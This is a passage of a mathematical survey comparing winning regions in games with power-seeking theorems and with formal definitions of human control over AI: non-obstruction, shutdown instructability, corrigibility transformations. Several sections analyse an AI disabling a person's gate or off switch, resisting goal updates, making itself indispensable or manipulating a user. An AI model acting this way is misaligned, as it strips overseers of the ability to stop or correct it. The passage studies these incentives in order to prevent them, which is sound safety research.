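The corresponding question for exact probabilities is also open. Given a stochastic game and a vector such as (0.7, 0.4), no known algorithm always decides whether the agent can achieve it. Graf and colleagues report that the more general problem with expected total rewards is undecidable if the agent may not randomize. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) solves the case of two objectives in games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. It shows that finitely many points are enough to describe the Pareto curve in these games. Ashok and colleagues' bounds eventually settle any vector clearly inside or outside the achievable set, but for a vector exactly on the boundary, they may keep approaching the required probabilities without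 ever deciding the question.

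## Power-seeking theorems compared with the intersection of winning regions

An agent in the intersection region I can achieve any goal in the family. Some writers on AI safety call this ability power, and argue that agents with very different goals would seek it because it helps with almost anything, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. If having power in this sense means being in I, an agent that preserves its options because any of several goals may be demanded would behave like an agent that seeks power for its own ends.

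*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the prediction as theorems about Markov decision processes. Its measure of power singles out I under certain conditions. But the theorems concern agents that already know their goals, and such agents often leave I at once.

### The POWER formula

In these theorems, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it passes through. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that is t moves away by γ^t, so distant rewards count for less. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected total that the agent can collect from state s. Turner and colleagues average it over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

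POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The total can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into a weighted average per move. POWER at γ = 1 means the limit of this average.

The formula finds the best policy for each reward function separately, then averages the results. It therefore describes an agent that learns its goal on arriving at s and can plan for it. This matches the case that led to I, in which somebody names the goal now.

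### The share of goals still reachable

Suppose the agent controls every state in an arena and there are k equally likely goals. Each goal has one target state, where the agent can stay, and a reward function that is 1 on that state and 0 elsewhere.

If a goal's target is n ≥ 1 moves away, the agent can collect a reward of 1 on every move from the nth onwards, for a discounted total of γ^n/(1 − γ). The goal contributes γ^(n−1)/k to POWER. A goal contributes 1/k if the agent is already on its target, and nothing if the target is out of reach. As γ approaches 1, the contribution of every reachable goal approaches 1/k, so POWER approaches the share of goals that the agent can reach. The region I is the set of states where this share is 1.

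In the six-state arena with the charging point and the two rooms as goals, the share of winnable goals is 1 at the hall h, 2/3 at the landing d and 1/3 at room a. Lowering the threshold on this share gives the regions found earlier by counting the goals that are winnable if named now.

POWER at γ = 1 equals 1 exactly on I as long as each goal has a positive probability, even if the goals are not equally likely. Whether the agent can stay on the target matters more. The walkway w has no loop, so a robot with a reward there can at best alternate between w and h, and the goal {w} contributes only half as much. The goal {d} contributes nothing at γ = 1 because the robot can visit the landing only once. One can fix this by adding a record of past visits to each state and giving the reward forever after the first visit.

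If chance affects the moves, POWER at γ = 1 is the average, over goals, of the agent's highest probability of reaching each one. The formula does not include an opponent. To include one, V* would have to be the value the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected value of the largest reward in R. That bound is 1 for these goals, so I consists of the states that attain it. Under other distributions, there may be no such states. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent's only long-term choice is among n terminal states, which it can never leave. POWER at γ = 1 is then n/(n + 1), the expected maximum of n such rewards. It is 1/2 for one terminal state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each additional terminal state raises POWER a little, and no particular value shows that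 every goal is still achievable.

POWER and winning regions both assume that the agent can find its best strategy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win, so they define a second version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent actually knows. The same problem affects I. If only one action in a billion leads from a state to a target, the state still belongs to the winning region, even though an agent that learns by trial and error may never find that action.

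### How discounting changes the ranking

The table gives POWER in the six-state arena for different discount factors.

| State | Formula | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | γ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| w, p | (1 + 2γ²)/3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| d | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| a, b | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three targets are two moves from the hall h, so its POWER is γ. From the landing, the robot can no longer reach the charging point, but each room is one move away, so the landing's POWER is 2/3 for every γ. When γ < 2/3, the landing therefore has more POWER than the hall, even though the hall is in I and the landing is not. When γ < 1/3, even room a, which the robot cannot leave, has more POWER than the hall.

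Winning regions don't depend on distance because reachability goals have no deadline. POWER discounts distant goals, so it separates I from the other states only if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. In an arena with n states, every reachable target is at most n − 1 moves away, so each state in I has POWER of at least γ^(n−2). From each state outside I, at least one of the k goals is unreachable, so its POWER is at most 1 − 1/k. POWER therefore separates I from the other states whenever γ^(n−2) exceeds 1 − 1/k. With 100 states and ten goals, γ = 0.999 is enough.

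POWER does not match the waiting region K, even when γ is close to 1. If only the two rooms are goals, the landing lies outside K but has POWER 1, the highest possible value, for every γ. POWER measures what the agent could do if it learned its goal now, not whether it could still reach that goal if it learned it later.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution D. If D assigns all the probability to room a, room a has the greatest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most distributions, and they define "most" without deciding which distributions are likely.

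The power-seeking theorems use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting the states so that the same rewards go to different states. For example, in the six-state arena, a reward of 1 at the charging point and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of six functions, one for each state that could hold the reward. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains all its permuted versions.

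Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if every orbit satisfies

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

It follows that f₁ ≥ f₂ for at least half of every orbit. "Most" may therefore mean exactly half, and it may include many ties. But the statement has to hold in every orbit, however unusual the reward function that generates it.

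### The options proposition

A fork with seven states illustrates the proposition that keeping options open tends to be optimal. The agent controls all seven states. At the fork f, the agent can stay there, go left to l or go right to r. From l, the only move is to a terminal state l1. From r, the agent can choose among three terminal states, r1, r2 and r3.

To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions, which record the expected discounted number of visits to each state under a given policy. Let a and a′ be two actions at s. Suppose that one can swap some pairs of states so that every visit distribution available after a′ becomes one that is available after a. The proposition then has two parts, which hold for every γ from 0 to 1:

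- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If the agent can enter the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, at s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

At the fork, a is the move to the right and a′ the move to the left. Swapping l with r and l1 with r1 turns the only route on the left into one of the three on the right. The swap also turns any reward function that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so no orbit can contain more functions that favour left than functions that favour right. The right also offers extra options that are uniquely best for some reward functions, which rules out the opposite claim that left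 is at least as good for most.

We can check this by counting. If one of the seven states has reward 1 and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, going right is optimal for four positions of the reward, going left for two and looping for one. For POWER, let D consist of four equally likely goals. Its orbit has 35 members, one for each choice of four target states. At γ = 1, r has more POWER than l in 25 of them, the same in nine and less in one, where the targets are f, l, r and l1.

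The swap has to preserve timing as well as the number of options. If the fork led directly to l1, without the stop at l, the agent would arrive one move earlier than it could on the right, and no relabeling could match the two sides. For agents that maximize their average reward over an endless play, Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem in which such delays don't matter, only the states where the agent can end up. It requires that the long-run outcomes under comparison share no states with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best.

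The options proposition can't be used to compare the walkway and the door in the six-state arena, because no relabeling turns either one's set of routes into part of the other's. The door leads to two rooms where the robot can stay, whereas the walkway leads to one such place and also allows cycles through the hall.

### A fork where the two ideas disagree

Now let the family of goals be the four terminal states at the fork. An agent that knows its goal goes right for three of them (r1, r2 and r3) and left for l1.

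An agent that must keep all four goals open can go neither left nor right, because going left gives up three goals and going right gives up l1. Both I and K consist of f alone, so the only permitted move is the loop at f. But looping there forever is not optimal for any of the four goals. Turner and colleagues' results also imply that agents that maximize average reward tend not to remain in any particular looping state, such as f.

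The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers "for each goal" and "there is a policy":

- **Options proposition:** for most goals, there is an optimal policy *for that goal* that goes right.
- **Intersection region I:** for each goal, there is a strategy that achieves it from the current state.
- **Waiting region K:** there is *one policy* for the waiting period under which, at every moment, each goal still has a winning strategy.

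The proposition allows a different policy for each goal. Three agents with different goals may all go right, but each then enters its own terminal state and gives up the other two on that side. "Keeping options open" here means preferring the branch with more possible destinations, because the one destination an agent needs is more likely to be there when its goal is unknown.

POWER agrees with K in this example. At γ = 1 it is 1 at f, 3/4 at r and 1/4 at l, so looping preserves the most POWER. Seeking POWER and acting optimally can therefore conflict. Turner and colleagues give an example with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, and going north with probability 1/3.

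In other cases, the two ideas lead to the same move. Turner and colleagues suggest that when a robot crosses a room containing a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the available options. An agent in K must also avoid breaking it if some goal in the family requires an intact vase. The two ideas differ where every available move is irreversible and makes a different goal unachievable. Turner and colleagues expect forks to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

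The six-state arena contains the same conflict. Two of the three goals favour going through the door, which K forbids. A count over a whole orbit gives a different result, because the orbit also includes rewards on the hall, the walkway and the landing. If one of the six states has reward 1, maximizing average reward keeps the robot among h, w and p in three cases and sends it to a room in two. In the remaining case the reward is on the landing, which the robot can visit only once, so all policies do equally well. The family of goals that somebody may demand therefore need not resemble the orbit used in the theorem.

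### A boundary and a quantity to maximize

A state is either in K or not, so an agent that only has to stay in K can move freely within it, whereas an agent that maximizes POWER prefers the states where POWER is higher. At γ = 0.9, a robot at the charging point can raise its POWER from 0.87 to 0.90 by returning to the hall, even if it has not finished charging, while a robot that only has to stay in K could remain at the charging point.

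Without discounting (γ = 1), the difference is smaller than it seems. If the agent controls every state, it can already reach anything it could reach later, so no move can increase the share of reachable goals. When chance affects the moves, a lucky outcome can increase POWER, but the expected POWER after a move is never greater than the POWER before it. This is because an agent that takes a given action now and continues optimally cannot do better than one that acts optimally from the start. Maximizing POWER therefore means losing as little of it as possible. An agent that starts in K and plans far enough ahead can keep its POWER at 1 by staying there.

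Acquiring resources can still help the agent reach a target. At γ = 1, POWER counts any target the agent could reach by acquiring and using money, even before the agent has the money. With discounting, acquiring the money can raise POWER because it brings the target nearer.

The larger the family of goals, the less POWER falls when one of them is lost. At γ = 1, losing one of three equally likely goals reduces POWER from 1 to 2/3, but losing one of 1,000 reduces it only to 0.999. With any discounting, an agent might give up that one goal to get slightly nearer to the rest. Staying within the boundary of K rules out the loss in both cases.

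The boundary is less useful once some loss is inevitable. If we remove the loop at f, K is empty, so the agent can't use it to choose a direction. POWER is still higher on the right, which has three goals, than on the left, which has one.

### An agent that does not yet know its own goal

One might reply that the conflict disappears if the agent is uncertain about its own goal, because it then has a reason to preserve options that it may need later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a game in which an AI system doesn't know its objective at first and a human communicates it later. The solution is to maximize expected performance over the plausible objectives.

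Suppose the agent makes one move and then learns its goal. If that move takes it to s′, the expected value of its position there is

E[V*_R(s′, γ)] = (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER_D(s′, γ) + E[R(s′)],

where D now describes the agent's own beliefs. When the possible next states have the same expected reward, the agent chooses the one with the greatest POWER. Uncertainty of this kind therefore does turn POWER into something that an optimal agent seeks.

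An agent that chooses by POWER can still give up a goal. At the fork, it compares POWER γ at f with 3/4 at r, so it waits if γ is above 3/4 and goes right if γ is below. In the six-state arena, suppose the charging point has probability q of being the goal and the two rooms share the rest. The landing then has POWER 1 − q and the hall has POWER γ. The robot prefers the door to waiting in the hall whenever q is less than 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 it gives up the charging point if the chance of needing it is below 10%.

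A longer wait makes guessing more attractive. Suppose the four goals at the fork are equally likely, the announcement comes after n moves, where n is at least 2, and rewards count from the moment the agent arrives. Guessing a terminal state at once has value proportional to γ²/4. Waiting for the announcement has value proportional to γ^(n+2), so waiting is better only if γ^n is greater than 1/4. At γ = 0.9, the agent waits if n is at most 13 and guesses otherwise.

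The gap disappears under stronger assumptions: there is no discounting or other penalty for waiting, every goal has positive probability, and the announcement is certain to come, though possibly after any number of moves. An agent that starts in K and controls every state can then succeed with probability 1, but only if it keeps every goal achievable until the announcement. If any of these assumptions fails, maximizing expected performance may mean giving up a goal.

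The theorems do not assume that the agent is uncertain. For Turner and colleagues, D can represent an observer's beliefs about the agent's reward function, and the results still apply if the observer knows that function exactly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the results with D as the agent's own beliefs. On that reading, the action most likely to be optimal can differ from the action with the greatest expected value. At the fork, going right is optimal with probability 3/4, and looping forever is optimal with probability 0. But if γ is above 3/4, an agent that will learn its goal after one move should loop once.

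Expecting to receive a new goal is also different from being unsure which goal one has. Unless its present goal includes serving later ones, an agent whose goal is r1 gains nothing by keeping l1 open, even if somebody is going to replace its goal with l1. It does best to go to r1 at once. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards preserving those desires, which would give the agent a reason to resist the change. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Neither conclusion gives the agent a reason to keep l1 open.

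### Objections to counting goals

Gallow's 2024 paper also questions the inference from options to power. He draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational. In a one-off decision between two acts, neither has an advantage on average. Besides the bias towards preserving desires, he finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last bias agrees with the three-to-one preference at the fork. But he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or ensuring survival, and he argues that having more choices later is not what people ordinarily mean by power. He adds that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take.

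In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. He models the agent's situation as a finite decision tree in which each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. If it also offers additional lotteries, an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely to choose it. This definition is close to the reasoning behind the intersection I, since a move that keeps every lottery available also keeps every goal achievable that was achievable before.

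However, neither exit from the fork offers everything the other does, so this definition does not rank them. Tarsney notes that most choices, if not all, involve such trade-offs. Allowing outcomes to change places makes more positions comparable, and the right exit then ranks above the left. But the general guarantee becomes weaker, because a random agent is only *at least as* likely to choose the higher-ranked position. In one of his examples, the position with more lotteries is no more likely to be chosen than the other, because its extra lottery appeals only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway.

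Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of random agents unless one assumes more about their preferences. For example, an agent facing four outcomes might have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one bad outcome prefers the first ability, while an agent that cares about a single good outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. POWER ranks these positions, but the ranking depends on D. The region I avoids the problem because it requires certainty for every outcome in the family, which neither ability provides.

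The closest match to I is Tarsney's notion of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent at f has absolute power over the four terminal states. No expected-utility maximizer prefers any other position to absolute power, and many would make sacrifices or take risks to obtain it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence tells us more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. But an agent with a known goal loses this power when it uses it to go to one terminal state, so it can want to enter I and still leave as soon as possible.

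Thorstad objects that the results of counting depend on how we divide the world into states. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single terminal state, which makes avoiding it optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that represent harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the options proposition implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Designers could then avert the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would value all these states much as it values shutdown has given up the argument from counting.

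The objection affects POWER much more than it affects the intersection I. Suppose we replace l1 at the fork with ten fully connected states and make each of them a goal. Going left is then better for ten of the 13 goals. At γ = 1, the POWER of l rises from 1/4 to 10/13, and that of r falls from 3/4 to 3/13. I and K still consist of f alone, because going either way still loses the goals on the other side. Duplicating a destination therefore doesn't change which moves the intersection permits at the fork. Other changes of description can affect the intersection, since states that record elapsed time can make all goals perish.

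Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even if most permutations of its values favour something else. To predict what agents will do, one has to know how training produces their values. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. The objection does not apply to I, because I is a requirement a designer can impose on an agent, not a prediction of how agents will behave. For the same reason, the existence of I is not evidence that agents will seek power.

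Another limitation is that the theorems describe optimal agents, while trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis reports a result, from work with Prasad Tadepalli, that covers many other decision procedures, called retargetable. Roughly, changing the parameters of such a procedure can direct it towards different outcomes. The thesis also gives lower bounds on the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking, and these bounds rise with the power at stake. These results answer part of the objection, but they leave the order of the quantifiers unchanged. Each parameter setting produces a separate agent, and an agent that goes right at the fork still gives up l1.

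## Definitions of human control: goals that another person will choose

In the cases so far, somebody names a goal and the agent pursues it. But a person who chooses a goal may want to pursue it themselves, and then an AI system mainly has to avoid getting in the way. The roles are then reversed, so the person needs the winning strategies and the AI is part of the environment in which those strategies have to work.

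### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a definition for this case to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them without being manipulated by them. An AI is non-obstructive for a set S of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse off for any goal in S:

V_P(on | π) ≥ V_P(off | π) for every goal P in S.

Here π is the AI's policy, and each goal P is a payoff function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The person has a policy pol(P) for each goal, and V_P is the expected payoff from following it.

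Turner illustrates the definition with a small game. If the AI is off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses between donuts, dogs and pancakes, and the game ends. An AI that picks pancakes obstructs everyone who would rather have one of the other two. The AI doesn't know the person's goal, so its one policy can't depend on that goal, and no choice suits every payoff function. To be non-obstructive for a wide range of goals, the AI has to leave the person some choices. For example, it could give the person a lot of money and switch itself off.

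For each goal P, let N_P be the set of AI policies that satisfy the inequality. The set of non-obstructive policies is the intersection of the sets N_P. The quantifiers are in the same order as in the definition of the waiting region K, so one AI policy must work for every goal, while the person may follow a different policy for each.

The intersection region I requires every goal to be winnable, whereas non-obstruction compares, for each goal, what the person can achieve with the AI on and with it off. Suppose the person can reach the charging point and room a without the AI, but not room b. The AI must then leave the first two within reach, but it need not make b reachable. An AI that does nothing and uses no resources always satisfies non-obstruction, even if no position keeps all three goals winnable. The drawback is that non-obstruction does not protect goals the person could not achieve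 without the AI.

A non-obstructive AI cannot reduce the person's average ability to achieve goals, whatever probabilities we assign to the goals in S. But an AI that raises the average for one distribution may still be obstructive, because it may make most goals easier to achieve and one harder.

Non-obstruction also differs from corrigibility. An AI that hides, pays for its electricity and later destroys itself obstructs nobody, although nobody can correct it. An AI may also accept every correction and still obstruct people, by acting so fast that the corrections come too late.

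### The person's policy and the baseline

Winning regions assume that a player uses the best available strategy. The policy pol(P) instead represents what the person would do, including any mistakes, so the definition can be used to detect manipulation. If a shopper ends up with blue shoes whatever colour they originally wanted, the AI that advised them has obstructed most of their possible preferences.

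In the online discussion of the definition, a critic objected that pol(P) causes problems whether it is idealized or realistic. If the definition assumes that people pursue every goal well, an AI can satisfy it by creating a situation in which only flawless decisions succeed. A real person would then fail, but the definition would not count this as obstruction.

If pol(P) is realistic, the baseline includes the person's mistakes. Suppose the person doesn't yet know which goal they have and would accidentally commit to a plan that is ideal for goal Q but only 40% as good for goal P. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling the person about it would lower the payoff for Q, so a non-obstructive AI may have to keep quiet. The definition also forbids the AI from lowering the payoff for one goal by 1, even if doing so would raise the payoff for every other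 goal by 10.

Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested allowing a small margin, so that the person must get, say, at least 98% of the baseline payoff for every goal. This would permit the advice, but the critic saw no general way to set the margin. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If each of 35 interventions can reduce the remaining payoff for the same goal by 2%, the person could lose about half of the original payoff for that goal.

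The baseline is also uncertain. If another AI would soon destroy the world anyway, an AI that does so first may obstruct nobody. Turner replied that the baseline should be what the designers could reasonably achieve on their own over a limited period, such as a month. He also said he meant non-obstruction as a way to analyse an AI's effects, not as a rule for the AI to optimize. On that reading, the objections about pol(P) matter less, but the definition gives no method for building a non-obstructive AI.

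### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study these ideas in a setting with a single shutdown decision. The AI acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI responds. It then either shuts down or continues, and the person receives some utility. Carey and Everitt call an AI's policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down with probability 1 if the person requests it, even in situations where the person would not normally do so.
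- **Vigilance:** the AI ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

Such a policy never gives the person negative expected utility. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, the vigilant person requests shutdown and the obedient AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, which is worth at least 0 by the caution condition.

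Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction in this setting by replacing the person's utility function with others and changing the person's behaviour to match. The change in behaviour corresponds to pol(P). The AI must do at least as well as shutdown after every such change. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that leave the person vigilant. If the AI might disobey or let vigilance lapse, some utility function makes this failure arbitrarily bad. The result partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, in a reply to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid obstruction. It doesn't remove the difficulty with pol(P), because it excludes people who stop paying attention when their goals change.

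Turner's non-obstruction compares an active AI with one that nobody switches on, whereas Carey and Everitt's compares it with shutting down an AI that has already acted. Their version therefore does not require caution. Suppose never starting the AI is worth 0, but its first action makes shutdown worth −10 and continuing worth −5. A vigilant person may let it continue, so it passes Carey and Everitt's test because −5 is better than −10, but it would fail Turner's because −5 is worse than 0. Requiring caution rules out an AI that makes itself indispensable in this way.

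An AI may also know when to shut down without taking instructions. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person. They show that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction, using the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The chatbot still shuts down when it should, because it works out from the user's behaviour what the user really values. But if the user instead cared only about being obeyed, the same policy would give a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, so the chatbot obstructs a goal the user might have had. Shutdown instructability does imply non-obstruction for every change that preserves vigilance.

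Vigilance and caution are hard to build into an AI because their definitions use the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this function could have the AI maximize it. They suggest approximations, such as training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

### A gate that a person controls

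Now suppose that the robot must still achieve whichever goal somebody names, but a person guards the door between the hall h and the landing d. We replace the edge from h to d with an edge from h to a gate g, which the person controls. From g, the person can let the robot through to d or send it back to h, and they can send it back every time.

If goals must be winnable whatever the person does, the robot can no longer win either room from the hall. The attractor for room a contains a and then d. It excludes g because the person can send the robot from there back to h, and it excludes h because h could be added only after g. So W2 shrinks to {d, a} and W3 to {d, b}, while W1 is still {h, w, p}. No state is in all three sets, so I is empty.

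Next, we give the robot an action at the walkway w that permanently removes the gate, after which the hall leads directly to the landing again. The states must now record whether the gate is in place, so there are two copies of h, w and p. From w, the robot can remove the gate and then reach either room. It can get to w from h and p, so all these states are back in I. The gate g is not in I, because the person might let the robot through to the landing, from which it can never charge.

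While the gate stands, the robot meets the requirement only if it can still remove the gate. Any move that gives up this ability leads back to the arena in which I is empty, so the robot may not make such a move before somebody names a goal. It doesn't have to remove the gate yet. But suppose the person can take away the tool it needs for this whenever it leaves w with the gate in place. Then both ordinary exits from w lead out of I, so the robot's only permitted move there is to remove the gate.

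The robot would then disable a person's means of stopping it, even before it had a goal. This follows from treating the person as an opponent and doesn't require assuming that the robot values power. Researchers have measured a related kind of interference in simulated agents.

Using a baseline, such as the robot doing nothing, only partly solves the problem. If the robot has no way to remove the gate, the rooms are not winnable at the baseline, so it cannot lose them. But if the robot starts with the tool, the rooms are winnable at the baseline, and giving up the tool still counts as a loss.

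The effect disappears if we assume the person cooperates. The gate then joins a winning region if either of its two exits leads there, as if the robot controlled the gate. The table gives I for the family {T1, T2, T3}.

| How the person counts | Robot can remove the gate | Intersection region I |
|---|---|---|
| opponent | no | empty |
| opponent | yes | h, w and p, with or without the gate in place |
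| cooperative | no | {h, w, p, g} |
| cooperative | yes | g, and h, w and p with or without the gate in place |

The robot can now give up its tool without leaving I, but it is no longer guaranteed to be able to reach a room. It can do so only with the person's help, much as a supervisor keeps tasks completable without forcing their completion. If somebody names room a and the person keeps the gate shut, the robot fails. This may be acceptable if the same person names the goal and controls the gate, since they can open it whenever they want the goal achieved. The loss is more serious if one person names the goal and another controls the gate.

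If we assume the person cooperates, K also includes g, so the robot may wait at the gate. But a person who doesn't know which goal is coming might let the robot through too early, and it could then never charge. One remedy is to assume cooperation only after somebody names the goal. Each winning region is then computed assuming the person helps, but until the announcement the robot must stay in I whatever the person does. This gives K = {h, w, p}, so the robot has to stay away from the gate but doesn't need to remove it.

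### Protecting the off switch

A designer can also make preserving the person's control an explicit requirement. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. wait for the person's approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. limit the impact on other goals;
5. do the assigned task.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that gains on the task cannot outweigh sacrificing the safety requirements. In a single-round game, Nayebi proves that an optimal AI always waits for approval, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, says only true things and incurs no impact penalty.

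The impact penalty compares k auxiliary goals, represented by reward functions u_1 to u_k, with a baseline:

penalty = (1/k) · Σ_i |E_∅[u_i] − E′[u_i]|

Here E_∅ is the expected value if the AI does nothing for one step, and E′ is the expected value after its move. Unlike non-obstruction, this measure penalizes improvements as well as losses. The penalty is zero only if every auxiliary goal has the same expected value after the move as after doing nothing, so the zero-penalty condition is again an intersection over goals. A small positive penalty gives much less protection because losing one goal among many hardly changes the average, as with POWER.

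If the gate counts as an off switch, the second utility penalizes removing it, no matter how the robot behaves afterwards. Turner's definition is more permissive because it evaluates the AI's actual policy. A robot that removes the gate but enters the rooms only when asked may leave nobody worse off. If the person counts as an opponent, however, forbidding the removal makes I empty again. A designer therefore cannot require both that the robot can reach the rooms against the person's will and that the person can keep it out.

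Preserving control does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can have negative expected task utility, and that an AI with positive expected utility need not be corrigible. He adds vigilance and caution as assumptions to prove that his design benefits the person.

### The cost of many objectives

Nayebi keeps the list of utilities short partly because of a result about the cost of agreeing on many objectives. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies N people and AI agents who exchange messages about M objectives. They agree on an objective if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε. If the largest task has D states, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

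M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With everything else fixed, going from ten objectives to 100 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 1,000. This is an upper bound, so it does not by itself show that agreement must be this slow. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that the slowdown is unavoidable when the number of tasks or agents is exponential.

These are the amounts of communication needed to agree on what the objectives are worth, which is a different problem from keeping them achievable. Once everyone knows the target sets, I and K are easy to compute, even for a large family that took a lot of communication to agree on. The amount of communication matters when an AI has to learn from people what each goal means.

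### Accepting a new goal and being able to achieve it

A person may also change the goal of an agent that is already pursuing one. Most goals give the agent a reason to resist the change, because it is less likely to achieve its current goal if it stops pursuing it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts a goal into a version that does not give the agent this reason.

The agent can reject updates without penalty. The reward for each action is the value it would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. Suppose a task is worth 10 and disabling the off switch reduces that value by 1. Doing the task and accepting updates earns 10 + δ, while disabling the switch first earns at most 9 + δ. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts updates. It maximizes only the immediate reward, which already includes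 the predicted future value of the task, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal from later changes.

However, this reward gives the agent no reason to keep other goals achievable. Suppose the robot's goal in the original six-state arena is room a, and the person may later change the goal to the charging point. The robot goes through the door at once. If the person changes the goal when the robot is on the landing, the robot accepts the new goal but cannot achieve it. Conversely, a robot that circles in the hall and ignores all instructions stays in I but will not pursue the goal it is given.

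The two properties can even conflict. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's optimal actions would be the same even if its goal were certain not to change. A robot that waits in the hall only because its goal may change fails this test, since it would otherwise go straight to room a. To make a corrigible robot wait, the designer has to make keeping options open part of the original goal, so that the robot values it whether or not an update is coming. Hudson recommends the same approach for vigilance and caution.

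His experiments also test acceptance. In one grid world, an agent heading to a target may receive a legitimate or an illegitimate shutdown signal, and it should disable only the source of the illegitimate one. Agents with the transformed reward usually did this, while agents with ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never did.

In another grid world, the agent picks ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it is updated to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. To succeed, the agent had to accept the update but otherwise act like an agent trained without updates. The transformed reward came closest to this standard, although a large bonus for being updated also worked well. The standard favors acting as if no new goal were coming, so it does not test whether the agent has kept the new goal achievable.

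The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a proof that the transformed goals perform best among corrigible goals and give the agent an incentive to let a person override an action midway. It also reports corrigible behaviour in language models given the transformed goal in their prompts. An override could stop the robot before it passes through the door, but once it has gone through, no change of goal could get it back to the charging point. Hudson acknowledges that permanent damage may occur before an update and proposes further work on incentives for conservative actions.

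## Experiments with simulated agents rewarded for keeping future tasks possible

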